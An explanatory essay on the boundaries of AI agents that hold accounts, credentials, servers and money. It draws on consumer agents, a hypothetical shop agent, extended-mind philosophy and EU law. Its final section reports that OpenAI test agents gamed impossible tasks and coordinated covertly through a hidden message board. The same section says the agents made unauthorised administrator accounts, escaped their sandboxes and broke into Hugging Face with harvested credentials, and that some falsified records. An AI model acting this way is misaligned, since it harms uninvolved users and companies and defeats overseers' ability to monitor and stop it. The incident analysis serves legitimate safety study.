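# Where an AI system ends once it holds accounts, tools and money

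## What is an AI agent made of, and what can it hold?

An AI agent is software that uses a trained AI model to carry out a task over many steps. It picks the steps itself and acts through other programs to read mail, run code, fill in web forms and pay for things. A chatbot returns text to the person who asked, while an agent built on the same model can send that text to a supplier, who may ship forty boxes of candles in response.

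An agent needs resources to do its work, and other companies provide most of them. A mail company runs the mailbox, a cloud company owns the servers, and a bank issues the card. After a few months of use, an agent can have logins at a dozen services, a rented machine or two, some money, a few helper agents and perhaps an arrangement with a human contractor. It is then no longer obvious where the system ends, which matters to anyone who wants to keep the agent within limits, work out who pays for its mistakes, or switch it off.

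### The parts

The core of an AI agent is the *model*, a trained network stored as a file of numbers called weights. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer and gives it input. Each running copy at work on one task is an *instance*. Thousands of instances of one model can run at once for different customers. They share the weights and usually nothing else, so ending one leaves the rest running.

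An instance only produces output, mostly text. The *harness* is the software around it that passes the model its instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The harness first sends the instance the task, any saved notes and a list of the available *tools*, which are functions such as "search the web", "read a mailbox" or "run this code". The instance returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. If the rules allow the request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the input and sends it all back to the instance. This loop repeats until the instance returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

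The harness, not the model, therefore accesses the mailbox, using a password or key that the model doesn't need to see. When people say an agent "holds" a password, they mean that the agent can get a service to accept the password, which is a looser sense than a person knowing one.

The harness also handles most of an agent's *memory*. In the usual set-up, the weights stay fixed while the agent works, and an instance "remembers" only the text in its current input. To keep information for longer, the harness saves notes to a file and loads them later. These notes can outlast the instance that wrote them, so a new instance can read them and continue its work.

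An agent can also start other agents, called *sub-agents*, to do part of its work. Each sub-agent has its own instance and working notes, and often uses credentials that the first agent passed down. Developers now build models to support this. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* lists "multi-agent orchestration", which means running several agents on one job, among the model's supported features.

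The last part is the *principal*, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The principal is not software, but nearly everything an agent legitimately holds can be traced to a principal who clicked "approve" or entered a card number.

### Credentials

A *credential* is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. *Revocation* means making a credential stop working. Four kinds of credential matter here, and they differ mainly in how long they last and how much access they give.

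A password usually gives access to the whole account. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* warns that an agent signed in to a website can read emails and files, share files, or modify account settings. Those settings often include the list of who else has access to the account.

An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands that a service offers to other software, and an API key works like a password for programs that use it. The service issues the key as a long string of characters, and any program that presents it can give commands and run up charges on the associated account. Many keys work until somebody deletes them, and a copy works as well as the original.

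Tokens are the more careful way to give an agent access. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one application access to an account at another, the user signs in at the service itself and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues the application a token, so the application never receives the password. The access token, which the application uses for routine requests, is short-lived. Giant Swarm's *Agent Platform security and SSO*, which documents a commercial agent platform, gives a default lifetime of 30 minutes.

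An agent can keep its access for longer than thirty minutes because the software on its side renews the token automatically. Under OAuth, the software commonly does this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. An agent that works for eight hours overnight goes through at least sixteen half-hour tokens but may need only one refresh token, and no one has to approve the renewals. To cut the agent off, someone has to revoke the refresh token, and at some services the last access token will keep working until it expires.

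Permissions are recorded in two places, the harness and the service it connects to. A user can tell ChatGPT to ask before it sends mail, which controls what the harness will do with its token for the mail service. But the mail service keeps its own record of what the token permits, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says such settings do not "change source-system access". Similarly, a company can stop its staff from connecting work accounts to ChatGPT outside its authorised workspaces, but OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* notes that the restriction does not automatically disconnect existing connections.

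### Everything else an agent can hold

Credentials matter because of what they give access to. The table shows who usually issues each kind of holding, who pays for it and who can take it away. Contracts or local law can change any of these arrangements.

| Holding | Who issues it | Who pays | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The account's owner chooses it and the service accepts it | The owner, for whatever the account buys | The owner, by changing it; the service, by locking the account |
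| API key | The service, at the owner's request | The owner, often per use | The owner or the service, by deleting the key |
| Short-lived token | The service, once the owner approves | The owner, for whatever the token permits | It expires; some services can also cancel it early |
| Refresh token | The service, along with the first access token | The owner, as above | The owner, by disconnecting the application; the service |
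| Account | The service, or an employer's administrator | Whoever pays the subscription | The service or the employer |
| Rented server | A cloud company | The card behind the cloud account | The account's owner or the cloud company |
| Money | A bank or card network, or whoever filled the wallet | The principal | This depends on the type of wallet: a bank can block a card, while some digital money moves only with its keys |
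| Scheduled job | The user or the agent sets it up and a platform runs it | The account it runs under | Whoever controls that account; the platform |
| Stored notes | The agent writes them | Whoever pays for the storage | The user or the storage company, if they can find every copy |
| Contract with a person | The person and the principal, sometimes through the agent | The principal | Either side, on the agreed terms; finished work remains payable |

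An agent with no servers can still hold a key that lets it rent them. A cloud company starts a machine within minutes of receiving a valid key and charges for it until someone turns it off.

Scheduled jobs are the least visible items in the table because they use no instance between runs, so a person looking for a running agent then would find none. A ChatGPT user can set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *Tasks in ChatGPT* also describes jobs that start when a message arrives in Gmail or a Slack channel. Users can share these event-triggered jobs, and OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that each recipient then schedules "an independent copy" that uses the recipient's own accounts and permissions. If the copy is independent, deleting the original will not remove it.

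### Two agents on general sale

By December 2026, two of the largest consumer technology companies already offered agents that work through their users' own accounts. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, three weeks later and extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, as announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In one of OpenAI's household examples, a Dot notices that a recently bought television is on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Even this small task requires some record of the purchase, a browser and a way to deal with the shop.

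Each Dot works from its own cloud computer, which the owner can open at any time to watch it (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). The Dot can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, the owner's laptop. Dots can now also sign in to websites with logins from ChatGPT's password manager or a separate one, 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

ChatGPT Wallet handles payments for the Dot. The owner enters a card once and then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). The Dot can therefore only request purchases. OpenAI expects that, over time, owners will set limits on spending, categories or time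 periods and hand purchases over entirely.

Muse has similar tools. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated cloud computer for each user, secure storage from which Muse can use passwords "without seeing them", and one-time card numbers from the payment company Stripe. The user decides, for instance, whether Muse may send mail or only read it, and can disconnect a service at any time. A second agent on the same machine, Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that permissions can be limited to a single task or service. These descriptions come from Meta. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) reported that Meta launched Muse despite internal concerns that the technology mismanages its access.

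Who pays for the computer that works for the user depends on the plan. Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) lists a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. On the free tier, Meta pays for the computer.

Several parties can cut off an agent's work or access, but none of them controls everything it uses. The owner of a Dot can stop a task from an activity screen. OpenAI runs a monitoring system that can pause or stop an agent over a safety concern. Outside businesses can refuse to deal with agents. Constantin reports that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

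So far, agents mostly use accounts that belong to the user, but that is starting to change. OpenAI has said Dots will get their own email addresses, and Riley describes a preview of specialist agents for jobs such as procurement, each with its own identity and credentials, assigned by the employer.

### The shop agent

Dots and Muse come back to a person before they spend. A small business that wants its stock reordered at night has a reason to drop that step, so suppose one does. The business is an online shop with a single owner, who is the principal. The owner sets up an agent to buy stock, and after a few months *the shop agent* has the following:

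- a mailbox, from which it writes to suppliers;
- a cloud key, meaning an API key that can run up to ten servers at $2 an hour each, with the bill going to the owner's card;
- a wallet with $2,000 in it, which the agent can spend without asking;
- two sub-agents, one comparing suppliers' prices and one sorting the mail;
- one nightly job, kept at the cloud company, which starts a server and a fresh instance, loads the saved notes and reorders whatever has run low;
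- a contract with one freelancer, who photographs new products.

The cloud key can cost the owner more than the wallet. Ten servers at $2 an hour each cost $20 an hour, which adds up to the wallet's entire $2,000 in 100 hours and to $14,400 in a 30-day month. Losses from the wallet are limited to its balance, but charges on the key continue until the owner, the cloud company or the card's issuer steps in.

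An agent's *resource footprint* is everything it holds, runs, pays for or has left behind, with or without permission. Its *reach* is everything it could affect or obtain, starting from that footprint. For example, if an agent has one key that lets it start ten servers, and none are running, its footprint contains the key and its reach contains the ten servers.

### Three reasons to draw a line

People want a boundary around an agent that holds accounts, tools and money for three purposes. *Containment* means keeping the agent from doing what its principal or the public has not agreed to. *Liability* means deciding who answers for harm it has done. *Shutdown* means ending its activity. There are competing tests for what belongs to a system, but even before choosing one, we can see that these purposes require different boundaries.

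Suppose the owner notices some odd orders one afternoon and closes the agent's window. This ends the running instance and both sub-agents. That night the scheduled job starts a server and a new instance, which reads the old notes and spends $900 from the wallet on unwanted phone cases.

Anyone containing the agent has to count what it could use next, including the $1,100 still in the wallet, the mailbox, and the nine servers that nobody has started. Those servers matter as much as the one now running.

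The nine idle servers don't matter in deciding who owes the bill, because they had no part in the purchase. The owner is central, despite having been asleep and not being part of the machinery, and the company that supplied the agent may be too. It also matters whether the phone case supplier has to take the cases back.

To shut the agent down, the owner must delete the nightly job and stop the server it started. The $1,100 and the mailbox can stay, because no instance will be running to spend the money or read the mail. Cancelling everything within the agent's reach would lose the shop's correspondence for no gain. Deleting only the job would stop the nightly run but leave a key good for ten servers where the next instance could use it.

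## What counts as part of the system?

If the shop's owner asked for a list of the agent's parts, the developer would name the model and the harness. The owner would add the mailbox, the cloud key and the wallet, and a security engineer might add parts that neither of them knew about. Each of them is using a different test of what belongs to the system. Five tests cover most of the answers people give, and they give different results for nearly everything an agent can hold.

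### Five tests

The *construction* test counts what the developer built and supplied, as we would with an ordinary appliance. The *permission* test counts what the principal has granted to the agent. The *control* test counts whatever the agent can direct now without anyone else's agreement, regardless of who built it or whether the principal granted it. The *dependence* test counts whatever the agent needs to keep running, and the *shared goals* test counts everything that works toward the same end.

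The table applies them to the shop agent. "No answer" means that the thing pursues no goal at all, so it cannot share one.

| | Construction | Permission | Control | Dependence | Shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | In | In | Partly: the agent can start instances but can't change the weights | In | In, while running |
| Mailbox | Out | In | In | Out: the agent runs without it, though to little purpose | No answer |
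| Cloud key | Out | In | In | Out, once a server is running | No answer |
| Owner's card | Out | Out: the owner gave it to the cloud company | Out: the agent can only add to the bill | In: unpaid servers stop | No answer |
| Wallet | Out | In | In | Out: the card pays for the servers | No answer |
| Two sub-agents | In, if they come with the product | In | In | Out: the work would take longer | In |
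| Nightly job | Out | In, if the owner approved it | In | In, at night | In |
| Freelancer | Out | The contract only | Out: the freelancer can refuse | Out | Partly |

If the system includes only what the agent controls, even the model and the harness don't clearly qualify. An agent can often start more instances of its own model but can't alter the weights, so this strict test only partly includes the most important component. If the system includes everything the agent depends on, it becomes too broad. The servers stop if nobody pays for them, so the owner's card and the bank that issued it would count as parts of the system, and there is no obvious reason to exclude the power station.

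### A password, a server, a sub-agent and a photographer

Suppose a supplier forwards an email thread that contains the password to its own stock system, and the agent uses the password to look up prices. The developer didn't build this access, the owner didn't grant it, and the agent would run just as well without it. Only the control test counts the password as part of the system. Anyone trying to contain the agent should use that test here, because a password works whether or not its user is allowed to use it. The permission test is still useful for showing that something has gone wrong, since it separates what the agent may use from what it does use. But it fails as a boundary because it puts the password outside the system, where nobody would look for it.

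A forgotten server is harder to classify. Suppose the agent rented one in March to compare two large catalogues and never turned it off, and the only mention of it was later deleted when the notes were tidied. The server adds $1,440 to the bill every 30 days. It counts under the permission test, because the owner's key allowed the rental. But the agent doesn't need it, and an idle machine isn't serving any goal. Whether the agent controls the server depends on the key, which the agent could use to get a list of machines from the cloud company and find this one. If the owner revokes the key in April, the agent loses control of the server, but the server keeps running. By then, the only link between them is that the agent started it. None of the five tests takes history into account, so the resource footprint has to include what an agent has left behind.

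If the price-comparing sub-agent runs on another company's model, it and the main agent count as two products by construction, even though they work as a team. The first developer could halt every instance of its own model while the price comparer kept running. By shared goals, the two agents are one system, since both are working on the same order of candles. Control mostly gives the same result, because the main agent sets the sub-agent's tasks, although the other company decides whether that instance runs at all. A person who wants the buying to stop needs to know about both agents and may need to contact both companies.

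The freelance photographer loosely shares the agent's goal, and so does the candle supplier, who wants the order to go through. If sharing a goal were enough to make someone part of the system, many of the shop's trading partners would be part of it. The agent has a contract that lets it send the photographer a request, but the photographer can turn it down or call the owner to ask whether it is serious.

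Even if a sixth test handled all four cases, people would still need it for different purposes. Someone trying to contain the agent relies on control and on the agent's reach. Someone working out who should pay starts with permission and construction, because these identify an owner and a developer who made choices. Someone trying to end the activity needs to consider dependence, along with the history needed to find the server from March.

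### When is a notebook part of a mind?

Philosophers debated a version of this question about people before it came up for AI systems. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that the skull has no special status as the boundary between the mind and the rest of the world.

Clark and Chalmers start with Tetris, the computer game where players turn falling shapes to fit gaps. Turning a shape in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 100, plus 200 to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Player and machine form a *coupled system*, in which each acts on the other. Removing the machine lowers performance just as removing part of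 the brain would, which is close to the dependence test.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about processing from a more contentious one, that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Clark and Chalmers illustrate the second claim with Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to see an exhibition in New York, he looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. His counterpart Inga remembers the address. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. They hold that the same is true of Otto before he opens the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her.

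They list four features that make the case so clear:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three features crucial but the fourth debatable, because people may pick up beliefs without consciously accepting them.

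The shop agent's saved notes meet most of the conditions on this list. The nightly instance loads them before every order, reads them easily and acts on them without checking. An earlier instance wrote them, which nearly meets the fourth condition if we leave out the word "consciously". The mailbox fits the list less well because anyone can write to it, and an agent that automatically accepted everything in its mail would soon make many unwanted purchases. The wallet isn't a store of information in this sense, so the list doesn't help us decide whether it is part of the system.

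Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto believes a new entry if someone has tampered with his notebook, but they don't settle the question. It matters in practice for an AI agent, because if an outsider adds a line to its notes, the next instance may well act on it. The fourth condition would exclude that line because the agent never accepted it, but anyone trying to contain the agent has to count it as part of the system.

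Other people can count as part of the system too. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, if there is enough trust, reliance and easy access between them. They even say that Otto himself is best seen as an extended system of man and notebook. On that view, the boundary depends on the relationship. A photographer who gets one email a month from the shop agent is a poor candidate for inclusion, while an assistant whose word the agent took on everything would be a better one.

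Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which means inferring "X is part of Y" from "X is connected to Y". The nerve cells that drive a muscle are very reliably connected to it but aren't part of it. They argue that to know whether something is part of a mind, we need to look at the thing's own nature, which requires a "mark of the cognitive".

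Adams and Aizawa's proposed mark of the cognitive has two elements. The first is content that doesn't get its meaning from convention. The written word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, whereas they think a thought about a dog gets its meaning naturally, without depending on anyone's agreement. The second is a particular kind of causal processing. They think the two in fact occur together only inside brains, though they accept that this could have been otherwise.

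Part of their evidence is out of date. They argued that brains process information differently from personal computers, phones and DVD players, and pointed out that only brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars. Computers now do all three, so these examples no longer give that claim much support. The processing may still be of a different kind, and the argument about meaning doesn't rest on them.

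Clark replied to Adams and Aizawa that nobody had said the pencil thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, but we still count it as part of the monkey's mind. For Clark, the question is when a mind has incorporated a thing and when it merely uses it. Even if a thing has the right nature to be part of a mind, some kind of coupling is needed to settle whose mind it belongs to. That seems right, but it leaves open where to stop. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, notes that arguments from similar function face a threat of "cognitive bloat", in which the mind expands to include far too much.

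The objection to coupling applies well to agents, since an agent's reliance on a bank doesn't make the bank part of the agent, however steady the relationship. The proposed remedy, a mark of the cognitive, is less useful here. It might separate the sub-agents from the wallet, but the owner needs a different distinction, because money from the wallet paid for the phone cases even though the wallet does no thinking.

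### One tree or 47,000?

Even if we considered only the models, it would not be obvious how many AIs there were. The same problem arises with Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah whose roughly 47,000 trunks share the same genes and a single root system. Each trunk is in a sense its own tree, since the others stay up if someone fells it, but the whole grove is also in a sense one plant.

A model's weights are something like the genes of a tree with many trunks, and its instances are something like the trunks. The comparison is meant to loosen our habit, learned from dealing with people, of treating the parts of an agent as inseparable. When a climber reaches a summit, nobody asks whether the body, the memories or the ambition got there, because they all arrived together. The parts of an AI system can be separated, as when an instance ends but its notes survive.

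A sub-agent that runs on another company's model is like a grafted branch. Apple growers often join a branch of one variety to the roots of another, and the result grows as one tree with two sets of genes. Pando's trunks share living roots, but separate customers' instances of a model are more like cuttings sold to thousands of gardens. These instances may still behave alike because they had the same training, which can matter if one is used to check another.

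It helps to ask what two actions have in common rather than whether two AIs are the same. Suppose the shop agent buys candles at 3 p.m. and phone cases at 3 a.m. There are at least six senses in which the same AI might or might not have made both purchases.

- **Weights.** If the same file produced both, they came from the same model. If the developer installed an update at midnight, they didn't, although a looser version of the test also matches models that grew out of the same first round of training.
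- **Context.** The afternoon instance was working from a day's messages and the night instance from saved notes, so here the answer is no.
- **Activations.** These are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it reads. Two actions share them if, for example, one instance writes an order and then reviews it in the same run, because the review can draw on numbers computed for the order.
- **Memory.** Both instances read the same notes, so the answer is yes.
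- **Reward.** During training, a developer may give one score to several actions together. Two companies could train their models on a joint task this way, which would make them the same by reward and different by weights.
- **Role in training.** A model that has sometimes trained as a buyer and sometimes as a checker may behave like two different AIs stored in one file.

Which sense of "system" matters depends on the purpose. An owner who wants a second agent to approve purchases should care about weights and activations, because a checker that shares them with the buying agent may also miss the same errors. For shutdown, memory can matter more than the model, because the owner could replace one company's model with another's, give it the old notes and have the phone cases arrive as before. Lawyers may need a different sense, either a *thin* identity that only ties an act to a human principal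 or a *thick* one that identifies the AI itself as a lasting unit.

### The words of the law

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines an "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The table goes through the definition in order.

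| Words of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | The shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | The hardware and software that enable the system to function | Model and harness, and perhaps the server they run on |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | It orders stock while the owner sleeps |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Self-learning that changes behaviour in use; optional | Saved notes might count, but nothing turns on it |
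| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer encodes, or that one can deduce from behaviour | Keep the shelves full |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The key feature, which excludes software that only follows rules people wrote | The model qualifies; the timer that starts the nightly job doesn't |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output; a decision takes effect without a person | An order from the wallet is a decision |
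| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An active effect on objects, digital spaces, data flows or other software | Mailboxes, suppliers' websites, a warehouse |

The first and last rows can conflict. A rented server is hardware that enables the agent to function, which puts it inside the system, but it is also something in the virtual environment that the agent can start, change and delete, which puts it outside. The definition gives no rule for choosing between these readings. Its main purpose is to determine whether something is an AI system, so that the Act can apply, and that doesn't require finding where a system that plainly qualifies ends.

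The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses nearly the same wording in its definition, which it revised in 2023. That definition also begins with a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, but it leaves autonomy and adaptiveness to a second sentence, which notes that AI systems vary in both. The Act refers to a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which slightly favours the construction test. Neither text mentions accounts, credentials or money.

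The Act also has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. The 2025 guidelines do not cover the difference between a model and a system. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated European Commission page, comes closest to answering this for agents. It says that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and is typically also a system, because it usually has an interface and the Act treats an interface as a system component. "AI agent" is not a separate legal category, and the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

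On this reading, a model with a harness around it will normally count as a system, which is roughly the construction test. But the word "typically" leaves some room for doubt. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported that the Commission's first views had prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as systems. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described agents as covered "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems. The Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

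The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the following month, come closer to defining when several agents count as one system. They cover AI used in sensitive areas such as policing, credit and employment, so they would apply to recruitment but not to buying candles. Suppose the owner has the agent choose a new shop assistant, with one sub-agent gathering applications, a second scoring them and a third writing the shortlist. Under the draft, AI systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person count as a single system. The draft expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting one system into harmless-looking parts. Parts that are "genuinely separable"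 and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose are excluded, so a tool that translates the shop's website would not count as part of the hiring system just because the same owner runs it.

This version of the shared goals test is better than the looser one, which counted the candle supplier as part of the system. It covers only AI systems and requires their outputs to feed the same decision. The draft goes by how the parts work together, so it seems to include a sub-agent on another company's model. But the purpose that counts is the one the provider intended, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents, rather than what the agents are actually working towards at a given time.

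### What an agent picks up after release

Timing is the weak point for an agent that acquires resources as it runs. Under the draft, the provider assesses the intended purpose before putting the system on the market or into service. At that point the shop agent has no mailbox, wallet or freelancer. Five months later it has all three, though its weights and harness are the same, and the definition doesn't make clear whether the system has grown to include them.

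The European Commission ties "adaptiveness" to learning that changes how a system behaves, so gaining new accounts, tools or money does not by itself count. For example, a second cloud key can double what an agent is able to spend without the agent learning anything.

The owner's choices can change the legal position. The European Commission notes that someone other than the original provider can take on a provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An owner who moves a buying agent into hiring may fall under the second rule. A line of small print also doesn't protect a provider who presents an agent as suitable for almost anything. If the provider doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, then under the draft those uses count as part of the agent's purpose. The last two rules depend on what the agent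 is for, and an owner who adds nine servers to an agent that buys candles hasn't changed that.

The European Commission says that, under the rules on models, a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether regulators designate it as posing "systemic risk", a status that brings extra duties to assess and reduce dangers. Tools are then evidence of how risky the model is, but they don't become parts of it. The designation also doesn't give the provider of the weights a list of what each customer's agent has opened, rented or bought.

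Soares (2026) reported in September, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Commission's answer to the timing problem is that providers of these advanced models have duties throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around ideas such as placing something on the market. Gori was concerned about models that reach real systems before release, when it is unclear how the powers apply.

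The same design causes a different difficulty after release. A long-lasting duty on the provider is valuable because it gives regulators someone to contact when an agent goes wrong months later. But the duty still attaches to a model, and by then the agent may have an email account, a rented cloud server and a login to a supplier's system that the supplier hasn't noticed. Other companies control these, so recalling the model would not cancel them.

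## What did OpenAI's agents hold in the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On the way they picked up credentials, machines and accounts belonging to people with no connection to the test. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had to work out what the agents held, and for several days neither company realised the other was dealing with the same agents.

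Most of the detail comes from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote a technical report on the incident and its own response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did and how they worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

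### Who acted

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, a model has to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", which proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

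Some of the tasks may be impossible. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them, about 22%. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a store of software packages they all used, and began leaving notes there. The notes soon became a message board, with conventions for replying, transferring files and claiming jobs.

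About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the other 500 had probably stopped running before the attack took off, rather than declined to join. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents already active on the board when it took off, and over 90% of them joined.

Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI includes when it sells the model to the public.

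The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. These took up about 1.2 million entries on the board, because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

The agent that started the board was working on an impossible task. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the first agent gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents. If an AI's identity depends on its memory, the second agent was a continuation of the first. But the first agent was still running that afternoon, testing a technique that other agents had posted, so both agents were at work for several hours.

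The figure of 1,200 is fairly solid for the main board, though agents also passed messages in other places. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their final set of about 1,300 transcripts produced well over 95% of that board's traffic. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The roughly 285 transcripts they had by the second visit turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third.

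The findings about why the agents acted as they did are less certain. Nobody could read that many transcripts in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes caught late, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, though as far as anyone found, these falsifications were all small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, and it removed some figures, including the sizes of the agents' budgets.

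### What they held

The table lists the main things the agents held. A *worker* here is a program on Hugging Face's servers that processes datasets for its live website. A *container* is an isolated space for running software on a shared machine.

| What the agents held | Whose it was | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| A message board in the package store | OpenAI's store | A rebuild erased it on 6 July; agents started another on 8 July; OpenAI disabled 311 repositories used for messages on 20 July |
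| Administrator accounts that agents had made | Nobody's, though on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI removed 22 on 20 July |
| 14 user credentials for Hugging Face | Individual users | Hugging Face revoked affected credentials and advised users to replace theirs |
| 41 production workers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and rebuilt the compromised machines |
| Credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging | Hugging Face | Hugging Face revoked and replaced them |
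| A container at Modal, a cloud company | A customer of Modal | Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents shut out |
| A storage account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | A user of that service | OpenAI arranged to preserve the public files and take them down |

The permissions that came with the test included none of this. The agents did have a legitimate shared login to the package store, and in May earlier agents had built the first message board using only that login. But OpenAI had given agents access to the store so that they could install software.

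Much of the list is credentials. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run code at Hugging Face, and that their speed and autonomy were new but their techniques were not. Credentials are also hard to inventory, because posting one on the board gave it to every agent that could read the post. Each of the 14 user credentials may therefore have had hundreds of holders.

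OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset on the morning of 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two at about the same minute and posting them immediately. Both accounts could be right if the agent posted its first finds before it had checked the rest.

The agents used some of the things they held to reach others. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. One account served as a relay, passing the agents' traffic on to other sites, and another stored data. The agents only read from the other two, which played no part in the attack. Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Modal was one of the four services. The relay therefore appears to be the Modal container, and the storage account appears to be the one at Organization 1.

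On 12 July, agents connected the Modal container to Hugging Face's private network. Modal ran the platform, a customer rented the container, and agents running on OpenAI's computers controlled it. According to Modal, the platform itself was sound, so the owner of the hardware had little reason to notice anything wrong. Several parties could each have cut the connection, but none could see all of it.

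The administrator accounts that agents made had no owner who might see an unfamiliar login and complain, as the owner of a stolen account might. Agents made the first two on 26 June, more than a week before responders found signs of them. On 9 July, agents also obtained access tokens for the package store that were valid for a year but did not carry administrator rights.

On 26 May, in unrelated work, OpenAI's agents had used six exposed user credentials to create a repository and a small web application at Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion. It also mentioned a few accounts that agents had used in other evaluations. The table covers only the July intrusion, so it is not a full list of what OpenAI's agents had acquired by then.

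### How two companies found the same agents

OpenAI had seen parts of this early. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Then on 4 July heavy agent traffic took the store down, and responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised.

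Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and on 13 July the company cut off the agents' access. Some agents recorded the change as it happened. One posted on the board that a credential had definitely stopped working, while another took the errors for an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had recorded more than 17,000 events and could describe in some detail what the intruder had done. It did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether that model ran on a provider's servers or the attacker's own. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

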